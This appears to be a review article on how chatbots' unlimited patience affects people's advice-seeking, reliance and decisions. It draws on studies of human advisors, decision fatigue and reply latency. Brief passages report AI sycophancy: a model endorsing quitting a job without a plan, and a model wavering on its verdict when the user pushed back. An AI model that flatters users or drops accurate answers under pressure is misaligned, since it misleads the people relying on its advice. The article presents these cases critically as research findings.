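# Unlimited Patience in AI Advisors and Its Effects on Human Judgment

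## What patience means in an AI advisor

An AI advisor is a program that people consult about what to believe or what to do. Most are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. These models learn from vast amounts of text how to produce a fitting continuation of whatever they receive. Researchers have mostly studied whether the advice is accurate and whether people follow it. Fewer studies have looked at a simpler property, which is that these programs keep answering for as long as someone keeps asking. That may change how much people ask, what they disclose, how long they deliberate and whether they check the answers.

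Suppose a person is thinking about leaving a job and raises the question fifteen times in one week. A friend will probably talk it through the first two or three times, then give shorter answers, and by the weekend say "you have to decide this yourself" or not answer the phone. A chatbot's fifteenth reply is about as long as its first, in much the same tone, and sets out the reasons for and against again. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people hand personal judgments to AI, begins with almost the same question about quitting a job. It suggests that models' "willingness to engage indefinitely" on questions with no clear answer may feed rumination, in which a person replays a problem without accepting it or acting on it. The study did not measure that effect. The fifteenth conversation could also be when the person works out what is wrong with the job.

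### Patience and its usual companions

An AI advisor is patient if it keeps answering without showing irritation or withdrawing, however long, slow or repetitive the exchange. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles patience.

Users seldom encounter an AI advisor's patience separately from its other qualities. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) examined why mothers were moving from Facebook parenting groups to language models, and one mother explained the appeal by saying "I can ask as many questions as I want". She immediately added that AI is always available and that there is no fear of judgment. Users may experience patience, availability and freedom from judgment as one thing, but an advisor can have any of them without the others.

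Constant availability is separate from patience because it concerns only whether a person can reach the advisor. A helpline that is open all night may limit each call to twenty minutes, and a very patient tutor may work only on Thursdays.

Speed could explain effects that seem to come from patience. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits for an AI answer made users less likely to keep asking. If people put more questions to a chatbot than to a friend, quick replies may account for part of the difference. Slowness is not always a drawback, though. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), participants found a chatbot that adjusted its pacing to the conversation smoother and more human-like, although a minority took the delay for poor performance. One complained that a slow AI "didn't even put in the effort".

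Patience is different from warmth, which is a matter of tone. An advisor can answer the same question for the fifteenth time in flat, dry sentences and still be patient, while a warm friend can run out of patience. Patience is also different from absence of judgment. A doctor may think a patient's drinking is foolish, say so, and still explain the test results a fourth time without annoyance.

Interview studies suggest that some users distinguish patience from an AI advisor's other qualities. A participant in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that people may become a little impatient when asked too many questions, but "AI would never get impatient". Another felt embarrassed when asking people for help, as if it created a debt. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise treats not burdening anyone as a separate reason to turn to AI, alongside availability and freedom from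 judgment. The social discomfort of asking for help includes embarrassment, indebtedness and the fear of annoying someone. Patience is most relevant to the fear of annoying someone, since a person could still feel embarrassed in front of a patient advisor who plainly disapproves.

Patience is most easily confused with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user more than the facts or the situation support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example close to the opening case, in which a model agrees that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A patient advisor that wasn't sycophantic would point out the missing plan on Monday and again on Sunday. Both qualities can feel like support, and users' ratings may not separate them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with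 versions of an AI that differed in how much they agreed. On a five-point scale for respect, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the ordinary version and two sycophantic ones. Someone who calls a chatbot respectful may be responding to its agreement as much as to its patience.

Patience also differs from constancy, which means keeping the same standard of accuracy throughout an exchange, and the same position unless new reasons come up. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wavered when the user pushed back. It was patient, in that it kept answering, but its verdict depended on how hard the user pressed. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, distinguished the texts, which were not clingy, from the anxious thoughts the user had described. Accuracy can also decline in long conversations without any pressure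 from the user. So a person who asks fifteen times may get fifteen courteous answers of uneven quality, and won't be able to tell from the tone which ones are weaker.

### Why a language model shows no fatigue

A language model has nothing comparable to the fatigue that builds up in a person over hours. It produces a reply by processing the conversation so far and computing one fragment of text after another, using a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay the same throughout an ordinary chat. The model also has no other commitments competing for its time. However, by the fifteenth question in a single chat, the text it processes includes the fourteen earlier questions and their answers, which can alter the next reply.

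A model can still sound impatient, because models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of exasperation. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and then rejected each answer over several turns. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1%. One Gemma reply came close to withdrawing from the conversation, announcing "I give up" and declaring that this was its last time with the user.

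Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the models they compared from three families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, expressed frustration at broadly similar rates. Post-training raised the rate in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. A short further round of training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. The absence of fatigue comes from how the models work, but developers train in the even temper and could train it out. These tests are a limited guide to advice because they covered 2025 models, the repetition took the form of rejection, and much of the frustration was self-reproach, whereas a tired friend would be annoyed with the person asking.

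Chat services also commonly cap how much a user can send in a given period, with tighter caps on free plans. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the service must drop or condense the early messages, or have the user start again. Some models can also end a conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability as a last resort in cases of persistent abuse or repeated harmful requests, though the user could open a new chat straight away. Unlike a friend's sigh, a usage cap doesn't indicate that the asking has gone on too long, because it applies equally to a first careful question and a fifteenth anxious one.

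### Measuring what advice does to a judgment

The standard measure in research on advice is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the full distance between that estimate and the advice.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the person in the opening case guesses that finding a new job would take 100 days. The chatbot estimates 160, and the person settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 30/60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value falls below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when someone overshoots it. It is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.

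Repeated consultations complicate the measure. If the person came back twice more and each time moved half of the remaining distance, the estimates would run 130, 145, 152.5, and the total weight after three consultations would be 0.875. In general, if someone moves a share *w* of the remaining distance each time, the total weight after *n* consultations is 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ. This is arithmetic, not an observed pattern, and people may well give a repeated estimate no further weight. But it shows how an advisor that never stops answering could move someone a long way even if no single answer is very persuasive. The formula also assumes that the chatbot gives the same figure each time. If its figure moved toward the user's with each round, asking again would mostly return the user's first guess, now endorsed by the chatbot.

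The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, but not whether moving was wise. If the job search takes 160 days, stopping at 130 was too cautious; if it takes 100, the person was right before asking. Two other terms describe reliance that goes wrong. Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own checking, and so following its errors or missing what it left out. If a chatbot gives the notice period as one month when the person's contract says three, not checking the contract because the chatbot has already answered is automation bias. Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment or a check would have done better, as when the person resigns because of the wrong figure.

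Deference means letting the advisor settle a question that the person could and would otherwise have decided. Someone who says "Just tell me whether to quit" is asking the advisor to do this. Deference can occur even when the advice is excellent, because it depends only on who decides.

When the advisor knows more, a weight of advice close to 1 may be right, and holding on to one's own guess is a mistake. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. A high weight of advice therefore doesn't prove overreliance. To detect it, researchers have to include some wrong advice and see whether people follow that too.

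A question such as whether to leave a job may have no correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues classify what the user asks for instead of scoring answers. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" is leaving the choice to the model, while one who asks "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is keeping it. The method counts requests, so it doesn't measure whether people follow the verdicts they ask for.

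### How many people ask AI for advice

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 68% of them had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information, and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil.

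Figures for American adults are lower and depend on the question. In late 2025, Gallup found that 25% had used AI for health information or advice, mainly to supplement medical care. A poll from February and March 2026 by KFF, a health policy organisation, put the share at 32% and found that 16% had used AI for mental health. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked specifically about chatbots and found that about four in ten adults used them to search for information, a quarter or fewer for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support.

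Anthropic analysed about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, defined as questions about what users should do in their own lives. Career questions made up 26% of these, or nearly 10,000 conversations. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, a broader category than personal advice, among ChatGPT's leading uses.

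These numbers show that advice-seeking is common, but none of these sources reports how often the same person returns with the same question, which is the figure that matters most for patience. Surveys count people who have asked even once, and Anthropic filtered its sample for unique users, which would remove most repeat visits.

### What the evidence can show

Comparing an AI advisor with a human one doesn't isolate the effect of patience, because the two differ in many other ways. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT, chatting with another participant, or getting no advice. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and its advice as more convincing. But the AI also wrote more (an average of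 525 words per conversation, against 65 from the human advisors), shared more facts, gave reasons more often and affirmed the participant's plans more often. Any of these differences could explain the ratings. The conversations also lasted only four or five minutes, which is hardly long enough for a human advisor to lose patience. Average donations did not differ reliably between the groups.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to varying only whether people believed they were talking to an AI. In their experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model, but some thought it was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI asked it to judge, decide or write for them in 20.0% of messages, compared with 11.1% among those who thought it was a person. The belief may explain this difference, but the model playing a human also wrote in a different style and replied after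 artificial delays. Even if the belief was the cause, patience is only one of the things that people might expect from an AI and not from a stranger.

It therefore helps to distinguish three grades of evidence. Direct evidence would come from an experiment that varied an advisor's patience and held its advice fixed. No published experiment appears to have done this, whether by making an advisor more patient or by having it express impatience. Such an experiment would not be hard to build. Two versions of a chatbot could give identical advice, with one adding "as I have already explained" to every repeated answer. Researchers could then record how often people asked again, what they checked and what they finally chose. Soligo and colleagues already have something like the necessary pair in the original and the calmer Gemma, but they tested the two models in scripted and automated conversations,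 not with people seeking advice.

Some evidence about patience comes from experiments that vary one trait that accompanies it, such as speed or agreement. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. They varied the AI's style separately from how it tailored its arguments to the person. Matching the style to the user's personality did not reliably change the rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, yet people did not rate that AI as more correct or trustworthy. An agreeable manner may matter less to a decision than it seems to, and ratings of an advisor are a poor guide to its influence. However, matching a style to someone's personality is not the same as being patient, so the result applies to patience only by inference.

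Human advisors offer evidence by analogy, because their patience varies and the people they advise notice when it runs out. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, starts with conclusions about human advisors and then asks how far they extend to AI. It cautions that people may judge some characteristics, such as competence, differently in the two. Impatience is probably another. A friend who sighs is under some strain, and the person asking has reason to care about that. Impatient words from a chatbot would not reflect any such strain, and users who know this might simply ask again. Studies of human advisors are therefore a better guide to what people avoid by asking an AI than to how they would react if the AI became impatient.

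## How the limits of human advisors affect those who ask

People who consult another person have to think about the advisor as well as the question. They may worry about looking foolish, taking up someone's evening or seeming ungrateful if they ignore the answer. Human advisors do get tired and annoyed, and they notice whether people follow their advice. The research on these limits applies to AI only by analogy, and only some of it concerns patience, but it gives a baseline for judging what changes when the advisor is a machine.

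### The social cost of asking

Embarrassment is one social reason people may avoid asking for help, even when they badly need it. *Managing a moral identity in debt advice conversations* cites a British study in which only 8% of people who said they needed debt advice had sought it. Some lacked knowledge or confidence, but embarrassment and shame were perhaps the most important barriers. *Embarrassment in consumer help-seeking* (2026) also describes a fear of seeming incompetent, lazy or dependent, which can stop a new employee from asking a supervisor for help. These are mostly fears of being judged, and patience alone would not remove them.

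*Why didn't you just ask?* (Bohns and Flynn, 2010) reports four studies in which potential helpers underestimated how much embarrassment deters people from asking for help. As a result, helpers may overestimate how many people will come forward. A manager who says "my door is always open" may take a lack of visitors to mean that nobody has a problem.

Advice from a friend is a favour, and a favour usually calls for one in return, so a person who has already had three long talks with a friend may feel too indebted to ask for a fourth. Paying an advisor settles the debt, but then each extra question may cost money. Studies of embarrassment don't show how much indebtedness alone discourages people from asking.

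People also fear annoying the person they ask, and they often exaggerate that risk. In *Asking for help is hard, but people want to help* (2022), the psychologist Xuan Zhao told Stanford News that people avoid asking because they assume the request will be an inconvenience. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) found that people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree to a direct request. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) studied 2,118 American adults using imagined situations, memories and live encounters. People who needed help underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helping would make them feel, and overestimated the inconvenience.

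Flynn and Lake argue that people underestimate how likely others are to help because they tend to overlook how awkward it is to say no. If so, a friend may agree to talk about the job again only because it is hard to refuse. Zhao and Epley argue instead that people asking for help give too much weight to reluctant compliance and too little to the wish to help. The difference matters for repeated requests because a friend's wish to help and their reluctance to refuse may fade at different rates. Both findings suggest that many people are too hesitant to ask the first time, but neither shows that a friend will welcome repeated conversations about the same job.

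### The cost of ignoring advice

People who ask for advice may also be penalised if they don't follow it. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) reported nine studies in which advisors penalised people who disregarded their advice. In an interview for Kogod School of Business' *Why Ignoring Advice Damages Trust at Work*, Blunden said that advisors felt less close to the person, took offence and became less willing to advise them again. In one study, more than half of the financial advisers said they had ended a relationship after someone ignored their advice. Experts reacted especially strongly. Blunden's explanation is that a request for advice confirms an expert's status, so they have more status to lose when the person ignores the advice.

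When advisors learned that a person had consulted others, they also thought less of that person and distanced themselves, because they expected their own advice to count for little. Comparing several opinions is a good way to improve a judgment, but it can harm the seeker's relationships with advisors. Blunden and colleagues trace the problem to a disagreement about what advice is for. Seekers think they are gathering information and widening their options, while advisors think they are giving direction and narrowing those options. Someone who asks three friends about leaving a job and then follows none of their suggestions may feel well informed, while each friend may feel their time was wasted.

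One of the paper's five authors is Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School. Investigators found false data in other papers that Gino co-authored, though Gino denies falsifying any. On the website Many Co-Authors, Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. In the entry for this paper, *Paper #33*, the other four authors all state that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for any of the eight studies listed (the paper's abstract reports nine). The entry also links to posted data. This is a reason not to discard the results, but the co-authors' statements can't replace an independent replication.

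The studies mainly show how advisors react, and those reactions can deter only seekers who foresee them. For these seekers, Blunden's recommendation is to tell advisors which parts of their advice were used, so that they feel valued. This may be sensible, but it leaves the seeker managing the advisor's feelings as well as making the decision. These reactions are not strictly about patience, since an advisor could answer questions all day and still take offence at the outcome.

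### Following advice to avoid giving offence

People sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would be awkward. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain call one form of this insinuation anxiety, the worry that an advisor will take a refusal as a sign that the person suspects them of bias. It tends to arise after an advisor discloses a personal interest. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and then mentions receiving a fee for each patient who joins. Before hearing about the fee, a patient could have declined for many reasons, but declining now may look like an accusation.

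Sah described a field experiment in the Los Angeles Times article *Why you find it so hard to resist taking bad advice*. A middle-aged man asked 253 ferry passengers to fill in a short survey for either $5 or a chance in a lottery that paid slightly less than $5 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less.

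Each group had only 60 to 70 people, so the difference between 8% and 20% could be due to chance. The rise to 42% is less likely to be chance, but it came from the women. Among women, 47% chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% when the advisor simply recommended it. Among men, 29% chose it after the disclosure and 32% after the simple recommendation. The researchers also ran three experiments in which participants only imagined being a doctor's patient. Disclosure raised insinuation anxiety in these experiments but did not make people more willing to follow the advice, and in two of them it made people less willing. The pressure may change decisions only when a real advisor is waiting for the answer.

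Disclosure can also make people feel that they owe the advisor a favour. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain examined this pressure in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). They paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A offered better prizes, and 98% of people preferred it in a pre-test. Some advisors, however, would get a prize only if the other person chose die B. The share of choosers who took die B was 42% when these advisors kept quiet about their interest and 76% when they disclosed it.

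Later experiments in the series tested ways to relieve the pressure. In one, 77% of choosers took the worse die when advisors disclosed their interest themselves. The share fell to 60% when the organisers disclosed it with the advisor's knowledge, and to 43% when they did so without the advisor's knowledge. In another experiment, some choosers could reconsider after the advisor had left. Among those whose advisor had disclosed an interest and recommended the worse die, 88% took it while the advisor watched, but only 50% kept that choice in private.

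Privacy removed only some of the pressure. When choosers decided alone from the start, 59% of those advised to take the worse die took it after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one. Some of the obligation may have remained because the advisor would find out the result later.

A person consulting a chatbot usually decides in private, can change course without telling it, and has no reason to think their decision will cost it a bonus. These advantages come from having no human onlooker with something at stake, so even an impatient chatbot could offer them.

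### What impatience can tell the person asking

An advisor's irritation is unpleasant, but it can be useful. The psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information holds that people use one another's emotional expressions to make sense of a situation. An observer may draw a conclusion from an expression or have an emotional reaction to it. Someone who hears an advisor sigh might think "I suppose we have covered this", or might feel ashamed and drop the subject. Both responses end the conversation, but the person learns something about the question only in the first case.

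In the job example, a friend's sigh on Saturday could mean that the worry is trivial or that the friend has already answered it. It could also mean that the person knows enough to decide and that more talk will add little. This last message may be the most valuable, because someone who keeps going over a decision can easily mistake repetition for progress.

A short-tempered advisor's sigh is weak evidence that a question is settled, because such an advisor sighs at open questions almost as often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rested friend sighs at 60% of settled questions and 20% of open ones. If the person asking thinks there is a 50% chance that the matter is settled, a sigh should raise that to 75%. After a bad day, the same friend might sigh at 80% of settled questions and 70% of open ones, and a sigh should then raise the estimate only to 53%. With an advisor that never sighs,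 the estimate stays at 50% unless the advisor says something useful.

An advisor's impatience misleads when it reflects the advisor's situation more than the question. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes one view that mental fatigue signals that a person's attention would be better spent on something other than more thinking. If that view is right, a doctor's weariness at the end of a clinic may be a fair sign that the doctor needs to stop, but it doesn't show that the patient would gain nothing from another question. An advisor may also become impatient because the question is hard and they don't know the answer. Someone who takes that impatience as a reason to drop the question would be giving up on one that needs more thought.

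People tend to overestimate how much they inconvenience others, so they may also see annoyance where there is none. Daniel Newark and colleagues suspected that people often wrongly expect someone who has refused one request to refuse the next. If so, a curt reply on a busy Monday could discourage someone from asking on Tuesday, when the advisor would have had time.

An advisor can give the same information without being impatient. A calm friend, or a chatbot, could say that this is the fourth conversation about the job and that no new facts have come up since the second. But the advisor has to notice the repetition and choose to mention it, whereas an impatient friend often sighs without meaning to. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding about advice.

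### Whether tired advisors give worse advice

The most famous evidence that tiredness affects judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. Many people took this to mean that tired or hungry judges refuse by default.

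Critics have given good reasons for doubt. Two of them interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but did not report whether it shrank. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, objected to the size of the effect, which is comparable to the average height difference between young men and women in the Netherlands. Lakens argued that if hunger impaired people that much, society would fall into minor chaos every day shortly before noon.

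Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that sensible timekeeping could produce a similar drop in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, and 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last slots therefore go mostly to refusals, while the longer, favourable cases move to the start of the next session. The drop is therefore weak evidence of fatigue, although the simulation doesn't prove that the real judges worked this way.

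A much stronger test used calls to a Swedish telephone service where nurses give medical advice. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, fixed their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. One of their main comparisons was between nurses on two shifts that overlapped in the afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked for about 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about 36 minutes and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in a near-random order, so differences between callers were unlikely to explain any difference in judgment.

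The researchers found no sign that tired nurses rated cases as more urgent or relied more on their usual rating for each type of complaint, though they had expected both. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, gave the same result. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. Urgency ratings did rise later in the day, probably because the mix of callers changed, so a cruder analysis would have made fatigue appear to have an effect.

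Andersson and colleagues also looked at call length, the closest measure of patience in their data. During the overlap, the tired nurses' calls were slightly shorter, by about 17 seconds on a typical call of seven or eight minutes. But calls were slightly longer just before breaks than just after them. The study did not record the nurses' tone or whether their ratings were correct, so the tired nurses may have sounded weary while judging just as consistently.

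In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 consultations with family doctors in Australia. For every 15 additional patients a doctor saw in a day, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, and the odds of prescribing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, fell by 21.9%. Data from an earlier period showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that a tired doctor takes the easier course by giving the antibiotic a patient may be hoping for and leaving prevention for another day. However, patients did not arrive in random order, and those with sudden infections may have been more likely to get late appointments. The researchers had also expected opioid and benzodiazepine prescriptions to rise over the day, but they did not.

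The Swedish study is better designed, and it makes a large general effect of tiredness on advice unlikely. The Australian results still allow for a narrower effect when good advice means persuading someone. The rise in antibiotic prescriptions appeared within the first ten patients of the day, which is early for doctors to be exhausted. The researchers think doctors may quickly lose the motivation to convince patients that they don't need the drug, which would mean that their patience ran out before their energy did.

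### What should change when the advisor is a patient AI

If these limits matter, people will probably ask an AI more questions than they would ask a person, and ask them earlier, especially on embarrassing subjects. Some of the benefit will come from not feeling judged, and experiments would have to separate that from the effect of patience. The benefit will also be smaller than the number of questions suggests, because people would otherwise have asked some of them to friends or colleagues who would have been glad to help.

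People should also find it easier to reject an AI's advice or compare it with other sources. If politeness explains much of why people follow human advice, the weight of advice should be lower for an AI than for a human giving the same advice. If it is equal or higher, something else must be replacing the social pressure, such as trust in the machine's knowledge or the detail of its answers. If users learn that an AI company profits from a recommendation, they should be freer to act on their distrust than the ferry passengers were.

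People will probably keep asking the same questions for longer if an advisor shows no impatience. This will help those who are still learning when a human advisor would have cut them off, but it may harm those who already know enough to decide. Averaging across both groups could hide these effects, so studies that record why people ask again would be more informative.

If the Swedish nurses are a fair guide, an advisor that doesn't tire should make little difference to routine judgments. It should help most when an unwelcome answer has to be explained repeatedly, but only if the advisor also keeps to that answer. An AI that politely refuses to endorse an antibiotic four times and agrees the fifth time has done no better than a doctor who gives in from fatigue.

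## What people ask and disclose when the advisor never tires

In a simple model, people keep asking questions as long as they expect the next answer to be worth more to them than the time and social discomfort of asking. In an example with invented numbers, answer number *n* is worth 12/*n* points to the person who may leave a job, so the first is worth 12, the second 6 and the third 4. The time each question takes counts as 1 point against asking, and worry about being a nuisance adds another 4 when the person asks a friend. The person therefore asks the friend only two questions, because the third answer's 4 points are less than the 5 points against asking. With a chatbot, only the 1 point for time counts against asking, so the person asks eleven questions. The eleventh answer is worth about 1.09 points, but the twelfth is worth exactly 1, which is no longer more than the time counts for.

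The table adds two friends who are easier to ask.

| Social cost per question | Questions asked | Total value of the answers | Value left after all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 27.4 | 17.4 |
| 0 (chatbot) | 11 | 36.2 | 25.2 |

The number of questions rises more than fivefold from the first row to the last, but the total value of the answers only doubles, because the later questions are less useful. Counting questions therefore overstates what people gain from a patient advisor. In this example, removing the last point of social cost also adds more questions than removing the other three together. A friend who is nearly always glad to help may still hear fewer than half as many questions as the chatbot.

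The rule assumes that people can roughly judge what an answer will be worth before they hear it, and that each answer is worth less than the one before. The second assumption fails if a vague first answer makes the follow-up the most useful question. The rule also assumes that the chatbot's answers are equally good and that people ask questions to get information. Someone who asks to calm a doubt may value the tenth answer as much as the first, and then the rule doesn't determine when to stop. It also leaves out later drawbacks, such as a friend's annoyance if the person ignores the advice.

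The example also subtracts the 4 points for social discomfort with every question. Fear of annoying someone probably works like this, and may grow with each repetition. Embarrassment about a subject tends to come only once, when a person first raises it. If the 4 points were subtracted only once, the person would ask the friend eleven questions too, once they had brought themselves to start. Patience should therefore mainly affect how long people go on asking, while freedom from judgment should mainly affect whether they begin.

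In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a "help-seeker's dilemma", in which workers weigh the benefit of help against the psychological and social downsides of asking for it. They cite an early study in which greater anonymity led employees to seek help sooner, and recent work by Zhai and Qu, who found that people felt less indebted when they sought help from AI instead of colleagues, and went on to seek more help from AI.

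### Whether people ask more

*From Content to Strategy* contains the most direct statements about patience, from interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle personal relationships. One participant said that AI "would never get impatient", whereas people might point it out if you repeat something a few times. Others said that with AI they didn't have to worry about annoying someone with too many questions. The researchers recruited people who already used AI in this way, so the interviews show that avoiding other people's impatience motivates some users, but not how common this is.

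Participants who felt that AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, because they had learned to manage without it or were wary of depending on it. This fits the rule, since learning lowers the value of the next question. Those who saw little effect on their relationships were more likely to continue, partly for help with their emotions. For them, the value of asking may have been something other than information.

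Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, came closer to isolating the social discomfort of asking. They gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text chat and told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI. In fact, the same person tutored both sessions, following the same guidelines, so the students' beliefs about the tutor varied while the tutor's actual patience should have stayed much the same.

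Five of the 27 students reported more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor. One worried about overwhelming the "human" with questions and felt more comfortable sending the "AI" several messages at once. However, 14 noticed no difference in their behavior. Some students suspected that the "human" was an AI, which could have weakened the effect. Students may also feel less guilty about asking a tutor questions than asking a friend, because answering them is a tutor's job. One student said that knowing a person was there made them try harder, so the pressure wasn't always harmful.

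Other evidence suggests that availability may matter more than patience. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants. When they described the AI's advantages in their own words, 25 mentioned availability and only 8 mentioned lower social barriers. Most of those who compared the two also rated the AI worse at clearing up confusion (61.1%) and at helping them understand concepts (58.1%). Students may ask an AI more questions because it is available at midnight, even if they would rather ask a person.

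Some questions people ask an AI also replace questions they would have asked each other. Chow and colleagues had 248 knowledge workers evaluate imagined work situations with and without AI. The workers said they would be less likely to ask colleagues for help after using AI for a task, particularly after brainstorming with it. These are only stated intentions, and people may act differently with a colleague at the next desk. But if the finding holds, the person in the example might ask the chatbot eleven questions and the friend none. That would be a loss if the friend knows something the chatbot doesn't, such as how unhappy the person was in their last job.

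### What waiting does to asking

The rule also predicts that people will ask less when they have to wait longer. *Worth the Wait?* tested this in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and compare the answers. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of these conversations. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points.

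A slow answer might also be long or difficult, which could itself affect whether people continue. The researchers therefore adjusted for the model and the length of the answer. They also used days when a model was running slowly for other visitors, since this delay was unrelated to the question. Both methods gave similar results.

The chance of a second question barely changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest 10%, with a typical wait of 111 seconds, it was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest 10%. The researchers also examined about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Half of these replies arrived within about 6 seconds, and most of the drop in how often people continued the conversation came between the fastest 10% and the next 10%. People may judge a delay against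 what they are used to, so even a short one could discourage someone who expects an instant reply.

These results measure the user's willingness to wait, not the advisor's patience. A chatbot that takes two minutes to answer is as patient as one that takes two seconds. Waiting is an inconvenience without social meaning, whereas a sigh can hurt or embarrass. The study therefore shows that a modest inconvenience can change how much people ask, but not how much impatience would deter them.

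On compar:IA, extra waiting reduced follow-up questions but had no detectable effect on which answer visitors voted for, so ratings can miss this kind of harm. The researchers point out that fewer questions are not always a loss, because a user may stop once they have what they need.

### Reply speed and impatient choices

Fast replies might also make users less patient. *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but distinct effect. People were more likely to choose a smaller, earlier reward when they believed an AI was advising them. The researchers suggest that the AI label brings fast processing to mind, which makes delays feel longer.

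In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday with help from either a human specialist or a chatbot. Before seeing their holiday options, they chose between a rebate of $30 now and one of $35 in four weeks. Those using the chatbot chose the immediate cash more often. Both groups waited 20 seconds for a reply, so reply speed can't explain the difference.

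Later experiments suggest even more clearly that fast replies don't cause the effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the AI took extra time to analyse the data. In an experiment on investment advice, it appeared when participants waited 15 seconds for the AI but not when the AI answered at once.

The effect also went beyond a preference for quick rewards. Participants who waited for an AI were more willing to choose food assistance that paid less each week but lasted 15 weeks instead of nine. They also preferred shorter car loans with higher monthly payments. Both choices make sense if a given number of weeks feels longer, since people want benefits to last and debts to end. Real loan data showed a similar preference for shorter loans among customers of LendingTree, which selects offers by algorithm, but these customers may differ from other borrowers in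 many ways.

The effect also disappeared when the researchers gave a calendar date instead of a length of time. If someone is considering a bonus when deciding whether to leave a job, an AI advisor might do better to say the bonus arrives on 1 March than in three months. This would guard against a possible effect of the AI label, and it would apply equally to a less patient chatbot.

### Whether people disclose more

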